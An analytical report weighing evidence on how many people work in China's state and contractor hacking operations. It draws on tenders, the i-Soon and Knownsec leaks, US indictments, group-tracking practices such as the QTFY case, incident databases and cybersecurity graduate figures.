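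If one in ten of the staff worked on hacking, including support staff, a department of 130,000 would have had 13,000 hacking staff, and a department of 20,000 would have had 2,000. That share is only a guess. The rest would have done signals intelligence, security or administration. Both totals would also leave out some of the PLA's hackers, because Krekel and his co-authors assign network attack, as opposed to spying, to a separate Fourth Department.

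### What recent tenders and job notices show

Costello's 2025 study of the Cyberspace Force applied the same methods to the PLA's new structure. He drew on thousands of documents, though he does not say how many were tenders or job notices. He got the address of the eastern Technical Reconnaissance Base from a tender website and the address of the western one from a university job site.

The result shows the organisation's structure but not its headcount. The eastern base has about seven offices and a training group, the southern and northern bases have at least ten offices each, and the western base has at least eight. The central base has at least six units in Beijing. These counts add up to 41 offices or units. The five bases would employ 4,100 people if each office or unit had 100, and 20,500 if each had 500. Costello gives no basis for choosing between those sizes, and the total excludes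 the Cyberspace Operations Base, which runs the offensive work.

Job notices can also lead to double counting. For the southern base, Costello cites pages from two universities' websites, both from March 2024. If both pages advertised the same vacancies, adding them up would count each job twice.

Construction records are better evidence of spending than of staff. Costello lists five sites of the Operations Base's electronic warfare unit, four of which date from 2021 or later. But the large dishes at these sites don't show how many people work there, and few of those people are likely to be hackers.

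No comparable study appears to have produced a headcount for the MSS from tenders and job notices. The method would also miss the staff of the ministry's contractors. Leaked company documents are a more direct source on them.

### Shared addresses and changing numbers

Analysts can't use floor space to estimate a unit's size when they can't tell which part of a site belongs to it. Taiwanese intelligence officials told the Taipei Times in March 2015 that the Third Department's Sixth Bureau, which spied on Taiwan, was on the campus of Wuhan University. Measuring the campus would mostly count lecture halls and dormitories. The eastern base's headquarters shares its site with an air force bureau, and Stokes found three translation companies at the address of one Second Bureau compound. The companies could have been fronts, suppliers or ordinary tenants. Margin Research's *Mobilizing Cyber Power*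 (2025) explains that universities and companies organise cyber militias, so the militias may have no separate premises to measure.

Units with several names cause a similar problem. Costello found the Cyberspace Operations Base under three other names, including "Information Technology Force", and one research institute with two cover numbers. A search for only one name misses some of the evidence, and an analyst who treats each name as a separate unit counts the same staff several times.

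Reorganisations make old headcounts harder to use. Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025) recounts that the Strategic Support Force absorbed the Third Department and that the PLA later broke up that force. The figure of 130,000 therefore describes an organisation that no longer exists. Individual bureaus are also hard to trace. According to Costello, the Strategic Support Force abolished the Sixth Bureau and gave its assets to the eastern base, but the old cover number, 61726, survived. He also lists a unit of the Operations Base in the same district of Wuhan, with the new number 32059, as the former Sixth Bureau. Even an accurate headcount of the bureau from 2015 would not show how many people went to the eastern base and how many to the Wuhan unit.

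Some purchases are never advertised on tender websites. The China Telecom memo that Mandiant found concerned six entry points for Unit 61398's fibre-optic cables, for which the military offered at most 40,000 yuan each, or 240,000 yuan in total. The unit negotiated directly with the company, whose staff suggested accepting a single payment because their normal rental method would be difficult to use. The deal is known only because somebody left the memo online. Outsiders can't see classified tenders either, so a total based on public ones is a minimum, and how far it falls below actual spending is unknown.

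Public sources can also disappear. Mandiant warned in 2013 that censors would probably remove the search results it reproduced before readers could look for them. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended foreign subscribers' access to some of its collections, including dissertations and conference papers, the kinds of documents in which authors name their units. *戰略支援部隊的網路戰能量*, a study of the Strategic Support Force's cyber capabilities by the Taiwanese defence researchers 吳 and 洪, describes the outside view of that force as limited and fragmentary, pieced together from scattered information.

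Some sources remain open. Costello could still use university recruitment pages from 2024, perhaps because a unit that wants graduates has to advertise where they will see it. But the remaining evidence is uneven, and it covers units that are hiring better than large units that are not. The gaps also make trends hard to read. If a unit's papers stop appearing after 2023, the unit may have shrunk or changed its number, or its staff may still be publishing where foreign researchers can no longer look.

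## What leaks and indictments show about contractors' staff and budgets

Contractors leave fewer public traces than military units, but the internal records of two have leaked. The fuller set belongs to i-Soon, a Shanghai company also called Anxun, and somebody posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 16 February 2024. *I-Soon Leak* (2024), a review by the security company KELA, counts 577 files, including duplicates. The files include 37 chat records from 2020 to 2022, staff lists with salaries, and a ledger of contracts.

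The files are probably genuine, since two i-Soon employees confirmed the leak in an Associated Press report (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). The files may still be selective, because a note posted with them accuses i-Soon of cheating government agencies, and whoever holds that grievance could have left out documents that made the company look competent. *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering*, by the French security company HarfangLab, found no sign of tampering but could not rule out missing or altered documents. It also warns that much of the leak is sales material, which deserves less trust than a salary list or a private chat.

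### How many people worked at i-Soon

Published figures for I-Soon's total staff range from about 70 to about 130. Kwiatkowski, in *A deep dive into the I-Soon leak*, reports 72 employees in registration documents and about 100 at the time of the leak. HarfangLab's "roughly 70" is probably the registration figure, since the two studies describe the company's history in almost the same words. Bernsen (2024), in *Same Same, but Different*, takes a figure of around 100 from the founders' chats and counts about 130 different names on the leaked staff lists.

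The figures of 72 and 100 can both be right if the first is older or covers only part of the group. I-Soon opened a subsidiary in Chengdu for research and hacking in 2015. It opened two more, mostly for sales and technical support, in Yunnan in 2017 and Jiangsu in 2020. Kwiatkowski does not date the registration figure or say which of these companies it includes. If it leaves out the two sales subsidiaries, their staff could account for most of the difference.

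Staff turnover could explain the 130 names. If a company of 100 people replaces 15 of them each year, its staff lists will contain 130 names after two years. That rate is believable because the chats show rival firms hiring each other's employees. The best single estimate is therefore about 100 people between 2020 and early 2024.

*The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), published by Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, cites press reports that i-Soon had offices in 32 other provinces, cities and regions. That is too many for a company of its size, since each office would have only about three people. The number may refer to customers instead. Kwiatkowski reproduces a list from i-Soon's website with exactly 32 entries: the Ministry of Public Security and the police of all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China.

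### How many of them were hackers

Another figure, of about 70, covers only i-Soon's hacking teams and leaves out the company's other staff. It comes from a sales presentation that shows three "penetration teams", a security research team and a basic support team. The BfV counts more than 70 people on the slide, while Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak* gives the number as around 70.

If the company had 100 employees, the slide implies that 70 of them worked in the hacking teams. The other 30 would have to run the company, sell in several cities, teach training courses and develop many software products, including tools for searching stolen email, controlling Twitter accounts, cracking passwords and investigating online gambling. Thirty people seem too few for all that. Either the teams included product developers, or the company exaggerated their size to impress customers.

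Bernsen quotes a 2022 message in which an i-Soon engineer gave a much lower number, counting only four or five people in the department who could break into a network. The company may have had 12 to 15 such people if "department" meant one of its three penetration teams, but at most five if it meant the whole hacking division. An engineer may also judge ability more strictly than a salesperson does. But even 15 would be only about a fifth of the 70 people on the slide who were supposed to be hackers.

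### Pay, contracts and money trouble

I-Soon paid its staff badly. Kwiatkowski reports that a secretary earned 2,000 yuan a month (about €250) and tentatively estimates the average wage at 5,000 to 8,000 yuan. The BfV describes wages as low and stagnant and says the company struggled to find qualified staff.

At those rates, salaries for 100 employees would total 6 million to 9.6 million yuan a year. Bernsen reports that the chief executive, Wu Haibo, claimed revenue of 70 million yuan ($9.7 million) for 2021 and expected to double it in 2022. Salaries would have taken only 9 to 14 percent of 2021 revenue, which should have left plenty of money.

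i-Soon seems to have been short of money. Krebs on Security reports that the founders often discussed flagging sales and the need for more government contracts in their chats. According to Bernsen, the company relied on investment from Qi Anxin, a much larger security firm, to pay its departments. i-Soon had already raised money from other investors in 2016 and 2018, and the founders were discussing another round.

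Several explanations could reconcile the revenue with the shortage. Wu may have exaggerated because he was a founder looking for investors. The salary figures may leave out bonuses and other staff costs, or customers may have paid late. Some of the revenue also went to other companies. I-Soon paid a Chengdu firm, NoSugarTech, each time it used a software flaw the firm had supplied, and it bought a data analysis tool from Chengdu 404, the contractor that American prosecutors link to APT41.

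The contract ledger offers a rough check on Wu's claim. KELA counts 120 contracts in it and dates the ledger and chats to between September 2020 and 2022. Most of the customers were local police bureaus. Infosecurity Magazine, citing the American security company SentinelOne, reports that data from Vietnam's economy ministry brought in $55,000 and data from other ministries brought in less. At $55,000 each, the 120 contracts would have earned $6.6 million over about two years, or $3.3 million a year, only a third of the revenue Wu claimed for 2021.

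Wu's claimed total is three times higher than a plausible sum of the contracts, which is a reason not to base a sector-wide budget estimate on it. Wu wasn't necessarily lying, since the ledger may be incomplete and software probably sold for more than stolen data did. Kwiatkowski notes that renewing maintenance on a single anonymising router cost about €15,000.

### What American prosecutors added

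In March 2025 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of eight i-Soon employees and two police officers, one based in Chengdu and the other in Shenzhen. The employees include Wu as well as the chief operating officer, the sales director, the leader of a penetration team and the head of the research centre. The U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* describes all ten as still at large. No court has tested the allegations.

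According to the indictment, i-Soon "at times had over 100 employees" and earned tens of millions of dollars between about 2016 and 2023. Both figures are consistent with the leaked files. The earnings total only weakly supports Wu's figure of $9.7 million for 2021, because an average of $3 million a year would also add up to $24 million over the eight years. The prosecutors may also have used the leaked files, which had been public for a year, so their figures may not be independent of the leak.

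As with Unit 61398, the number of people charged does not indicate the size of the organisation. Eight people from i-Soon were charged, but the company had more than 100 staff.

The indictment alleges that i-Soon worked with at least 43 MSS or MPS bureaus. The Associated Press found a client page on the company's website that listed 11 provincial-level bureaus and about 40 city police departments, while Kwiatkowski's list included the police of every province. The website was advertising, and a "customer" could have bought anything from a training course to years of hacking. *Attributing i-SOON* (2024), a study by the American security company Recorded Future, adds the PLA to the customers. According to Bernsen, the contract requirements of a military customer in Hubei and the police in Haikou included regularly collecting the contents of victims' mailboxes.

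Prosecutors also said i-Soon charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it successfully hacked. If all of the $9.7 million that Wu claimed for 2021 had come from inboxes, i-Soon would have sold about 970 at the lowest price or 130 at the highest. With 100 employees, that is between one and ten inboxes per person. The real number was probably lower because the company also sold software and training.

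The number of sales, however, can differ from the number of break-ins. When i-Soon chose its own targets, it could sell the same inbox to two bureaus or fail to sell it at all. The BfV describes a chat about data on NATO's secretary general, in which clients saw an excerpt and were not interested, so a count of sales would miss that operation.

I-Soon also taught MPS employees to hack without its help. A count of contractors would leave these employees out because they worked for the police.

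### Knownsec and Chengdu 404

Knownsec is a larger Beijing company, best known abroad for ZoomEye, a search engine for internet-connected devices. More than 12,000 of its internal documents surfaced in November 2025, but they have so far provided less evidence about staff and money than the i-Soon files.

Resecurity, an American security company, obtained the full set of leaked documents. Its *Knownsec Data Breach* describes two staff lists but gives no total for either. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* (2026) identifies 22 employees by name, but its researchers had only 65 documents. Knownsec's own profile, reproduced without a date by Rankiteo, a website that rates companies' security, lists over 900 employees for the whole company. The count of 22 therefore reflects how little of the leak DomainTools had and is not an estimate of the size of a hacking team.

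Knownsec's staff of 900 is no better as a count of hackers, because the company protects websites. The customers that Resecurity lists include China's central bank, its largest electricity company and two universities. Knownsec has a cloud defence department, and Resecurity also lists seven groups or departments for military products, two of them marked inactive. If 5 percent of the staff worked on foreign hacking, that would be 45 people, and if half did, it would be 450. The published staff lists don't show which is closer.

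Researchers disagree about how much the leak reveals. DomainTools describes Knownsec as an arm of China's security services that develops tools for every stage of an intrusion. Risky Bulletin's *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked* agrees that the company is a major military and intelligence contractor, but cites the researcher NetAskari's view that its "cyber weapons" look like ordinary tools that police forces worldwide buy. The number of staff at KnownFuture, a Knownsec subsidiary, might be more useful than the figure of 900, because *The KnownSec Files* (Costello, 2026) connects KnownFuture with PLA cyber units and military procurement.

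The one apparent budget figure in the leak is doubtful. Resecurity read the note "391" on a project as 39.1 million yuan (about $5.6 million) of government funding. DomainTools treats it as a project code, and its file list includes worksheets for "Project 391". DomainTools is probably right, since Knownsec also had a "Product Technology Center 141", and a budget would be an odd name for a project.

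Resecurity also says that one of Knownsec's customers, the MPS's Third Research Institute, has 2,200 staff, and describes 1,900 of them as "field operators and technicians". They are government employees, not contractors. Probably few of them hack, since the institute's departments test security products, develop technology for narcotics and economic crime cases, and publish a journal.

The case against Chengdu 404 is even less useful for estimating headcount. American prosecutors unsealed charges against several of its employees in September 2020, but Krebs on Security's account gives no figure for its total staff. In the i-Soon files, Kwiatkowski found that the two firms had agreed not to poach each other's employees. Chengdu 404 later sued i-Soon over a software contract.

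### From one company to an industry

A simple way to estimate how many hackers contractors employ is to multiply the number of firms similar to I-Soon by the staff of each, then by the share who work on hacking. The number of firms is by far the least reliable of these three inputs, and it limits how reliable the estimate can be.

The published counts for i-Soon suggest that a firm of its type has 70 to 130 employees. The sales slide suggests that 70 percent of employees work on hacking, including support staff. The low value of 30 percent is an assumption that would fit a company whose staff mostly built and sold products.

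The number of firms is highly uncertain. Recorded Future refers to "numerous other similar entities" without counting them. Ten is a very low estimate, because Malachiński counts 13 front companies around APT40, though some of those may have had few real employees. A high estimate can be based on Sichuan, whose government named i-Soon one of its "top 30 information security companies" in 2021, according to Krebs on Security. If all 31 provincial-level regions had 30 such firms and every one of them hacked for the state, there would be 930. That is surely too many, because Sichuan's capital is a centre of the industry and most security companies defend networks.

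The table starts from 100 firms with 100 employees each, half of whom work on hacking. That gives 5,000 people. Each row changes only one of the three inputs.

| Input changed | Low value | Hacking staff | High value | Hacking staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees per firm | 70 | 3,500 | 130 | 6,500 |
| Share who work on hacking | 30% | 3,000 | 70% | 7,000 |
| Number of firms | 10 | 500 | 930 | 46,500 |

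The first two inputs each change the total by about a factor of two, while the number of firms changes it by a factor of 93. The total rises from 210 people to almost 85,000 as all three go from their low to their high values.

Counting only operators would widen the range in the second row but not change this conclusion. If only 5 percent of the staff could break into a network, as the engineer's message may imply, the share would range from 5 to 70 percent, a factor of 14, which is still much smaller than the factor of 93.

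The number of firms is so uncertain that multiplying it by the staff per firm can support almost any total someone already believes. The FBI's ratio implied about 55,000 hackers. If each contractor had 50 hacking staff, 1,100 contractors could supply all of them, and 110 could supply a tenth. Neither calculation is evidence for the FBI's estimate, because the number of firms is assumed.

Revenue gives a weak upper limit on the number of firms of i-Soon's size. If 930 firms each earned the $9.7 million that Wu claimed, they would take in about $9 billion a year. That would be about 41 percent of China's largely defensive cybersecurity industry, if Malachiński's $22 billion figure for the industry refers to annual sales. The real number is therefore probably well below 930, unless Wu greatly overstated his revenue.

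Firms also vary widely in size, and an estimate that counts them without weighting them by size would not account for this. i-Soon's founders compared their hundred or so employees with the thousands at Qi Anxin. If half of Knownsec's 900 staff worked on hacking, that company alone would have as many hacking staff as nine average firms in the table.

Subcontracting causes the second problem, double counting. The Record reports that contracts often pass through third parties instead of going directly from an agency to the firm that does the work. If a large company receives 1 million yuan and passes 700,000 to i-Soon, their combined revenue is 1.7 million yuan, although the government spent only 1 million. Staff are less likely to be counted twice, unless an estimate calculates their number from revenue.

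### Was i-Soon typical?

I-Soon is a poor guide to China's best suppliers. SentinelOne's analysis in *Unmasking I-Soon* (Global Security Mag) describes a company that competed for low-value hacking contracts from many agencies. Bernsen doubts that it could have entered the Tianfu Cup, China's leading contest for finding software flaws, on its own. HarfangLab found no sign that it could develop its own exploits. When the founders discussed flaws from the 2021 contest, they could not get the code from the police and thought some of it would be difficult to turn into a working attack.

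A supplier of zero-days might have only a few highly paid researchers and a handful of customers, but it could contribute more to Chinese hacking than i-Soon, which had a larger staff. Other contractors may also have had some of the more valuable work. According to Kwiatkowski, the leaked target lists included a note beside Britain's foreign ministry that another contractor had already taken it.

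The way these files became public adds another bias. Many researchers suspect an angry employee leaked them, although HarfangLab's analyst thought a foreign hacking group was more likely. Either way, leaks will tend to come from firms that treat staff badly or protect their own systems poorly. The BfV reports that China responded by classifying data on government contracts as a state secret, so future leaks may also be rarer or less informative.

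Still, i-Soon was not at the bottom of the industry. An analyst told Krebs on Security that it held the highest secrecy classification available to companies not owned by the state. American prosecutors named the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Commerce Department among its victims. Recorded Future links i-Soon to several tracked hacking groups, including one it considers among China's most active. I-Soon is probably a reasonable example of the mid-sized firms that serve police and provincial security bureaus. That part of the market may employ many people without doing the hardest work.

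### What low prices mean

I-Soon's prices look low for the theft of a foreign ministry's email. One possible reason is that China has so many hackers that their labor is cheap. At Kwiatkowski's estimated wages, $1 million would pay 75 to 120 people for a year. If hackers are that plentiful and cheap, a provincial bureau with a modest budget could buy a lot of hacking, and several firms would compete for each contract.

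Alternatively, customers may have paid little because i-Soon's products offered them little. Kwiatkowski found that the company's main testing platform added almost nothing to free tools except a simpler interface. Employees complained that products received too few updates and that customers were unhappy with them. The company relied mostly on phishing, which tricks people into giving up their passwords or opening malicious files.

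If hackers are cheap because they are abundant, a small budget could support many capable operators. If they are cheap because their work is poor, the same budget could pay for just as many people, but only a few of them could get into a well-defended network. The engineer's count of four or five supports the second view, at least for i-Soon.

But crude methods often worked. Recorded Future found victims in at least 22 countries, and the leak included call records from telecommunications companies. HarfangLab concluded that i-Soon's main difficulty was processing stolen data rather than breaking into networks. Low prices may therefore also reflect poorly defended targets. An expert quoted by The Record made this point, arguing that defenders should try to make breaking into their networks as expensive as possible.

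The prices also depend on the buyer. Government agencies were i-Soon's main customers, and a firm with nowhere else to sell stolen email may have to accept what they offer, even if skilled hackers are scarce. At Kwiatkowski's estimated pay, even the cheapest inbox, at $10,000, would have covered an average employee's salary for 9 to 14 months. That sale was very profitable if one person could break into an inbox in a week, but i-Soon could have lost money on it if the work took a team several months and most attempts failed. The published analyses don't give the number of failed attempts or the hours behind each success, so they don't show how much hacking a given budget bought.

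## Counting hacking groups, incidents and shared infrastructure

Security companies see the work of contractors such as i-Soon through intrusions into customers' networks. They sort these intrusions into tracked groups and publish reports on them, so outsiders can update a count of China-linked groups more easily than a count of staff. But these groups do not match organisations neatly, partly because of how the companies form them.

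### How intrusions become a group

An analyst usually starts with one intrusion and looks for others that resemble it. The main clues are malware (malicious software) that few other hackers use, servers that appear in more than one attack, and similar targets. Analysts have no common rule for how many of these clues must match.

The number of hacking groups a security company reports depends partly on which similarities it uses to link intrusions. In a hypothetical set of four intrusions, the first and second share malware and a server, the second and third share only a server, and the third and fourth share only a type of target. A company that accepts any single match will report one group. One that accepts any match except targets will report two, and one that requires two kinds of match will report three. Companies also see different victims, and one that didn't know about the second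 intrusion would have no reason to connect the first with the third.

The FBI built its picture of a group called QTFY in a similar way, although it could also use search warrants. According to the news website The Bureau, which describes an FBI affidavit unsealed in August 2026, the investigation began in August 2019 with two failed attempts to break into a NASA server. The attackers' internet address led to an account in the name of a man in Changsha and to two Gmail addresses. Using warrants served on Google, the FBI then found five connected accounts, which held years of complaints from other organisations under attack. Those complaints linked the same hackers to attacks on a medical centre in Ohio, an insurance agency in Missouri and a South Korean financial institution.

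Each company also uses its own names. Microsoft's names for Chinese groups end in "Typhoon", CrowdStrike's end in "Panda", and many of Recorded Future's begin with "Red". CISA (2025), an alert from the American cybersecurity agency, described activity that overlapped with reporting on Salt Typhoon, OPERATOR PANDA and RedMike, among other names. Adding up the companies' lists would count these as three groups. Treating the names as synonyms could also be wrong, because "overlapped" means only that the companies reported some of the same intrusions. Zero Day's *How the Infamous APT-1 Report Exposing China’s PLA Hackers Came to Be* reports that an older group, which Mandiant called APT1, was also known as the "Comment Crew", so one PLA bureau had at least two group names.

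Google (which owns Mandiant), CrowdStrike, Microsoft and the non-profit organisation MITRE all keep lists of hacking groups. Each list's total depends on which victims the organisation can see, how much evidence it requires before naming a group, and whether it removes inactive groups. If it keeps them, the total can only rise, even when the number of active groups is falling.

### Why a group is not a workforce

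i-Soon is the clearest case of one employer behind several groups. Recorded Future linked the company to three of them: RedAlpha, RedHotel and POISON CARP. An analyst who assumed that each group had 100 people would have counted 300, about three times i-Soon's actual staff. The company's sales slide also showed three penetration teams, but that doesn't mean each team was one of the groups.

The company's customers help to explain the split. The Department of Justice indictment alleges that i-Soon worked with at least 43 MSS and MPS bureaus in at least 31 provinces and municipalities, and that these bureaus sometimes operated independently of one another. A bureau concerned with Tibetans and one concerned with foreign ministries would send the same contractor after very different victims. A security company that relied heavily on targets to identify groups could easily mistake the contractor's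 work for that of two groups.

Sometimes a group does match a single employer. The Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* identifies Flax Typhoon as hackers working for one Beijing company, Integrity Technology Group. The botnet was a network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices. DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* (2025) describes Salt Typhoon as directly overseen by the MSS and supported by nominally private contractors, which would mean that the name covers at least two kinds of employer.

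Criminal charges are a poor guide to the size of a hacking group or a company. The Department of Justice's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions* names seven defendants as part of APT31, a group that worked for the MSS. In March 2025, the department announced charges against the ten defendants in the i-Soon case and only two members of APT27.

The number of people represented by a list of 50 groups depends on the assumed size of each group. At seven people per group, as in the APT31 case, the total is 350. If i-Soon's 100 employees made up three groups, the average is 33 per group and the total is about 1,670. If each group is a company of i-Soon's size, the total is 5,000. The evidence gives no reason to prefer one of these multipliers, and a real list would probably need all three.

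### QTFY, a supplier with many customers

The QTFY case poses the opposite problem, because several organisations depend on the same supplier. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF), attributes the group to Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a company founded in 2018. Some of its hackers had served in the PLA and used their contacts there to get contracts.

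The company had two main products. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable systems and tried to exploit them. QTRouter hid where attacks came from by sending their traffic through hijacked devices, rented servers and commercial proxy services.

The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* reports that the MSS and the PLA were the main users, and that QTFY also had customers outside the government, whom the FBI did not name. The joint advisory lists nine organisations that had business relationships with QTFY as of June 2026: two MSS units, a provincial environmental construction office, a branch of the centre that tests software for the government, and five companies. None of the nine is a PLA unit, but two of the companies had bid for projects at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Technical traces showed that government personnel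 or QTFY staff had used QTRouter in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan.

The two MSS units also connect QTFY to better-known names. One had done business with a Sichuan company associated with Salt Typhoon. The other, in Guangxi, had signed two contracts with i-Soon in 2019. An analyst could therefore find the same government customer in reports on different groups.

It is unclear whether QTFY should count as a group. *The infrastructure quartermaster*, a study by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the American network operator Lumen, treats it as a "quartermaster" that supplies hackers with scanning and hidden routes instead of breaking into networks itself. The FBI's affidavit alleges that QTFY did both. The affidavit probably deserves more weight on this point, because the FBI had access to the hackers' email accounts, while Lumen mainly observed network traffic. Still, trackers could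 reasonably either list QTFY as a group or leave it out as a supplier, so their counts may differ.

Shared suppliers also weaken one of the main clues analysts use to group intrusions, the servers they come from. If an MSS bureau and a PLA unit both attack through QTRouter, their intrusions may come from the same servers, and an analyst who relies on servers may count them as one group. Lumen found that QScan's machines moved to new blocks of internet addresses about every 30 days, so an analyst who relied on addresses alone might make the opposite error and count a new scanner each month. Some of the addresses also belonged to Fastlink, a commercial service that Chinese consumers use to get around censorship, so an ordinary customer could share an address with a hacker.

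Neither the joint advisory nor The Bureau's long account of the affidavit gives a headcount for Nanjing Xinjiuwei. Counting the five Google accounts would not give one either, because the FBI found that the same user had opened several of them.

A staff number would still have to be used carefully, because groups that share a supplier can have its staff counted more than once. Suppose four customers each have 20 operators and share a supplier with 15 infrastructure staff, for a total of 95 people. An analyst who treats the customers as separate groups, each with its own 15 infrastructure staff, would count 140.

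### What two million tasks say about labour

QScan processed over two million scanning and exploit tasks on one day in 2024, according to an FBI agent's affidavit quoted in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026). That is about 23 tasks per second. Doing them by hand in a day, at one minute each, would take more than 4,100 people working eight-hour shifts.

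QScan was automatic, so no such workforce existed. A central server put tasks in a queue, rented machines outside China carried them out, and another server collected the results. Many of the tasks were simple, such as copying a web page or listing an organisation's addresses. Lumen found that most of QScan's traffic was probes of a single packet, the smallest unit of data sent over the internet. The company could have doubled the number of tasks by renting more machines, without hiring anyone.

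QScan also held more than 200 exploits, which are a slightly better guide to labour because somebody had to write or adapt each one. If each exploit took a developer a week, 200 would take one person a little over four years, or about half a full-time job over the eight years since 2018. At a month per exploit, it would be about two full-time jobs, which is a small team for a system that attacked organisations around the world. QTFY may have needed even less labour, since it also traded exploits with freelance hackers.

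People still had to rent new machines every month, maintain the software and deal with customers. Lumen observed that once QScan had found a promising target, an operator took over and continued the intrusion through the hidden routes. This part of an intrusion is harder to scale. In May 2024, within days of the disclosure of a flaw in a Check Point security product, QTFY took data from more than 300 organisations. An analyst who spent one day on each victim's files would need more than a year of working days to review them all.

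High scanning volume is therefore evidence that a group has money for servers and a few competent engineers. It is almost no help in estimating the number of operators, who may work for the customers rather than the company that runs the scanner.

### What counts as an incident

Incident databases avoid some of the problems with group names, but they need their own rule for what to count. For 2005 to 2023, the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) recorded 240 attacks from China, about 52 percent more than the 158 it recorded from Russia.

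The small size of both totals is more striking than the gap between the countries. China's comes to about 13 attacks a year. If China had the 55,000 hackers that the FBI's ratio seemed to imply, that would be one recorded attack a year for every 4,000 or so hackers. EuRepoC must also define an attack very differently from the FBI, which counted more than 90,000 in 2009.

The QTFY case gives an idea of how far apart the possible counts are.

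| What is counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked groups | 2018–2026 | 1 |
| Entries in the joint advisory's timeline | 2018–2026 | 23 |
| Organisations that lost data through the Check Point flaw | May 2024 | More than 300 |
| Tasks that QScan processed | One day in 2024 | More than 2 million |

A database that counted each victim separately would record more incidents from the Check Point campaign alone than EuRepoC recorded for China in 19 years, while one that counted campaigns would record a single incident. This choice could greatly change a comparison between China and Russia, because counting by campaign lowers the total more for a country that often hits hundreds of organisations at once.

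Of the 23 entries in the timeline, which the agencies call a sample, eight describe scanning followed by a failed attempt to get in, and two record complaints that reached one of the hackers' email accounts. Anyone adding the case to a database would have to decide whether failed attempts count, and press reports would not always help. The Record, for example, refers to an attack on the US Senate in 2026 that the advisory describes as a scan and a failed attempt to get in. The Bureau places all of the Check Point campaign's 300 or more victims in the United States, while the advisory places them around the world.

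EuRepoC records more cyber operations from China than from Russia. This is reasonable evidence that researchers have found and published more Chinese operations, but not that China has more hackers.

### What group counts are good for

Group counts are most useful when one tracker applies the same rules for many years. A rise in its count of active Chinese groups then suggests a change, though it may be a change in detection. Ryan English, a security engineer at Lumen, told CyberScoop that researchers are more often discovering private companies that build networks for China, and that some had been in business for years before anyone found them.

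Three cases show how misleading the date of discovery can be. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) lists the Chinese botnet systems that the US government has disrupted since December 2023. The first, the KV botnet, had been active since at least February 2022. The second, Raptor Train, dated from May 2020. The third belonged to QTFY, which had worked for the Chinese government since at least 2018, though its systems may be newer than that. The authorities disrupted the newest operation first, so a chart by date of disruption would make the industry appear to grow between 2023 and 2026, even though all three were already at work by early 2022. Trackers can partly correct for this by dating each group from its first known activity.

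A fall in activity should be interpreted with the same caution. The Justice Department said that seizing three internet domains had disabled both QScan and QTRouter, and Lumen expects the loss of one such supplier to weaken several hacking campaigns at once. Several groups could therefore go quiet in the same month even if no operators lost their jobs. The effect may not last. Uren cites Lumen's finding that a sister network of the KV botnet has more than doubled in size since the disruption.

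Lists of groups are better evidence of the range of China's targets. QTFY alone targeted energy companies, hospitals, election systems, universities and defence contractors. Lumen saw QTFY's customers take an interest in advanced physics, bioinformatics and satellites. Choosing such targets and understanding the stolen files takes expertise, so a wide range suggests that the customers employ, or can call on, many kinds of specialist. But a scanner that checks the whole internet will reach every sector, so the targets that operators later returned to are more informative than those it only probed.

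Tracking groups can also reveal changes in organisation that a headcount would miss. By 2022 Kozy thought that groups tied to the MSS, such as APT41, had in many ways overtaken the cruder PLA intrusions of earlier years. If an MSS group appeared for every PLA group that vanished, the total would stay the same, so trackers can see that shift only by working out whom each group serves. A more recent change is the move to shared suppliers. In April 2026 the NSA (2026) and its foreign partners issued guidance on covert networks of hijacked devices that multiple China-linked actors were using. If ten units each stop running their own network and rent one from a company like Nanjing Xinjiuwei, the number of groups may stay at ten while fewer people maintain networks.

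## Graduates, competitions and militias as measures of supply

Counts of groups and incidents include only hacking that somebody has noticed. Another approach is to count the people who could do it, such as security graduates, competition players and part-time reservists. Chinese universities, companies and local governments publish many of these figures, often to attract students and staff. But they measure the supply of potential hackers, most of whom will never break into a foreign network.

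### Degrees, graduates and the 3.27 million

The most quoted figures come from the Chinese Ministry of Education's *2022 White Paper on the Live-Fire Capabilities of Cybersecurity Talents* (2022). A ministry committee supervised it, and two universities and Integrity Technology Group led the drafting. The US Justice Department identified the company's hackers as Flax Typhoon. The table also includes a newer count of universities from Global Times' *Over 600 universities introduce cybersecurity-related majors* (2024).

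| What the figure counts | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities with a cybersecurity-related major | 626 | June 2024 | Global Times |
| Universities where cybersecurity is a "first-level discipline" | 34 | 2022 | Chinese Ministry of Education |
| Universities with a master's programme in it | 73 | 2021 | Chinese Ministry of Education |
| People trained each year | About 30,000 | 2022 | Chinese Ministry of Education |
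| People working in cybersecurity | About 100,000 | 2019 | Chinese Ministry of Education |
| Estimated shortage | 700,000 to 1.4 million | 2019 | Chinese Ministry of Education |
| People needed | 3.27 million | Forecast for 2027 | Chinese Ministry of Education |

The figure of 30,000 graduates a year is probably too low by now, since it would mean only 48 for each of the 626 universities. China's State Council expected 12.22 million college graduates in 2025, about 400 times that figure, and many of the other graduates studied computing or mathematics. Counting by degree title can also miss people trained specifically for security work. Global Times reported in 2026 that China's first university devoted entirely to cybersecurity, in Wuhan, would open that autumn with majors in artificial intelligence, data science, software engineering and computer science, none of them named for security.

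The white paper's preface gives 3.27 million as the shortage in 2027, but its first chapter gives it as the total number of people China will need. CGTN's *China's demand for cybersecurity talents to reach 3.27 million by 2027* (2022) uses "demand" in its headline and "unfilled positions" in its text. The first chapter is probably right, because it also gives a total need of 1.55 million for 2020, close to the 2019 workforce plus the upper estimate of the shortage. Either way, the number is a forecast of need, not a count of vacancies, and training that many people at 30,000 a year would take 109 years.

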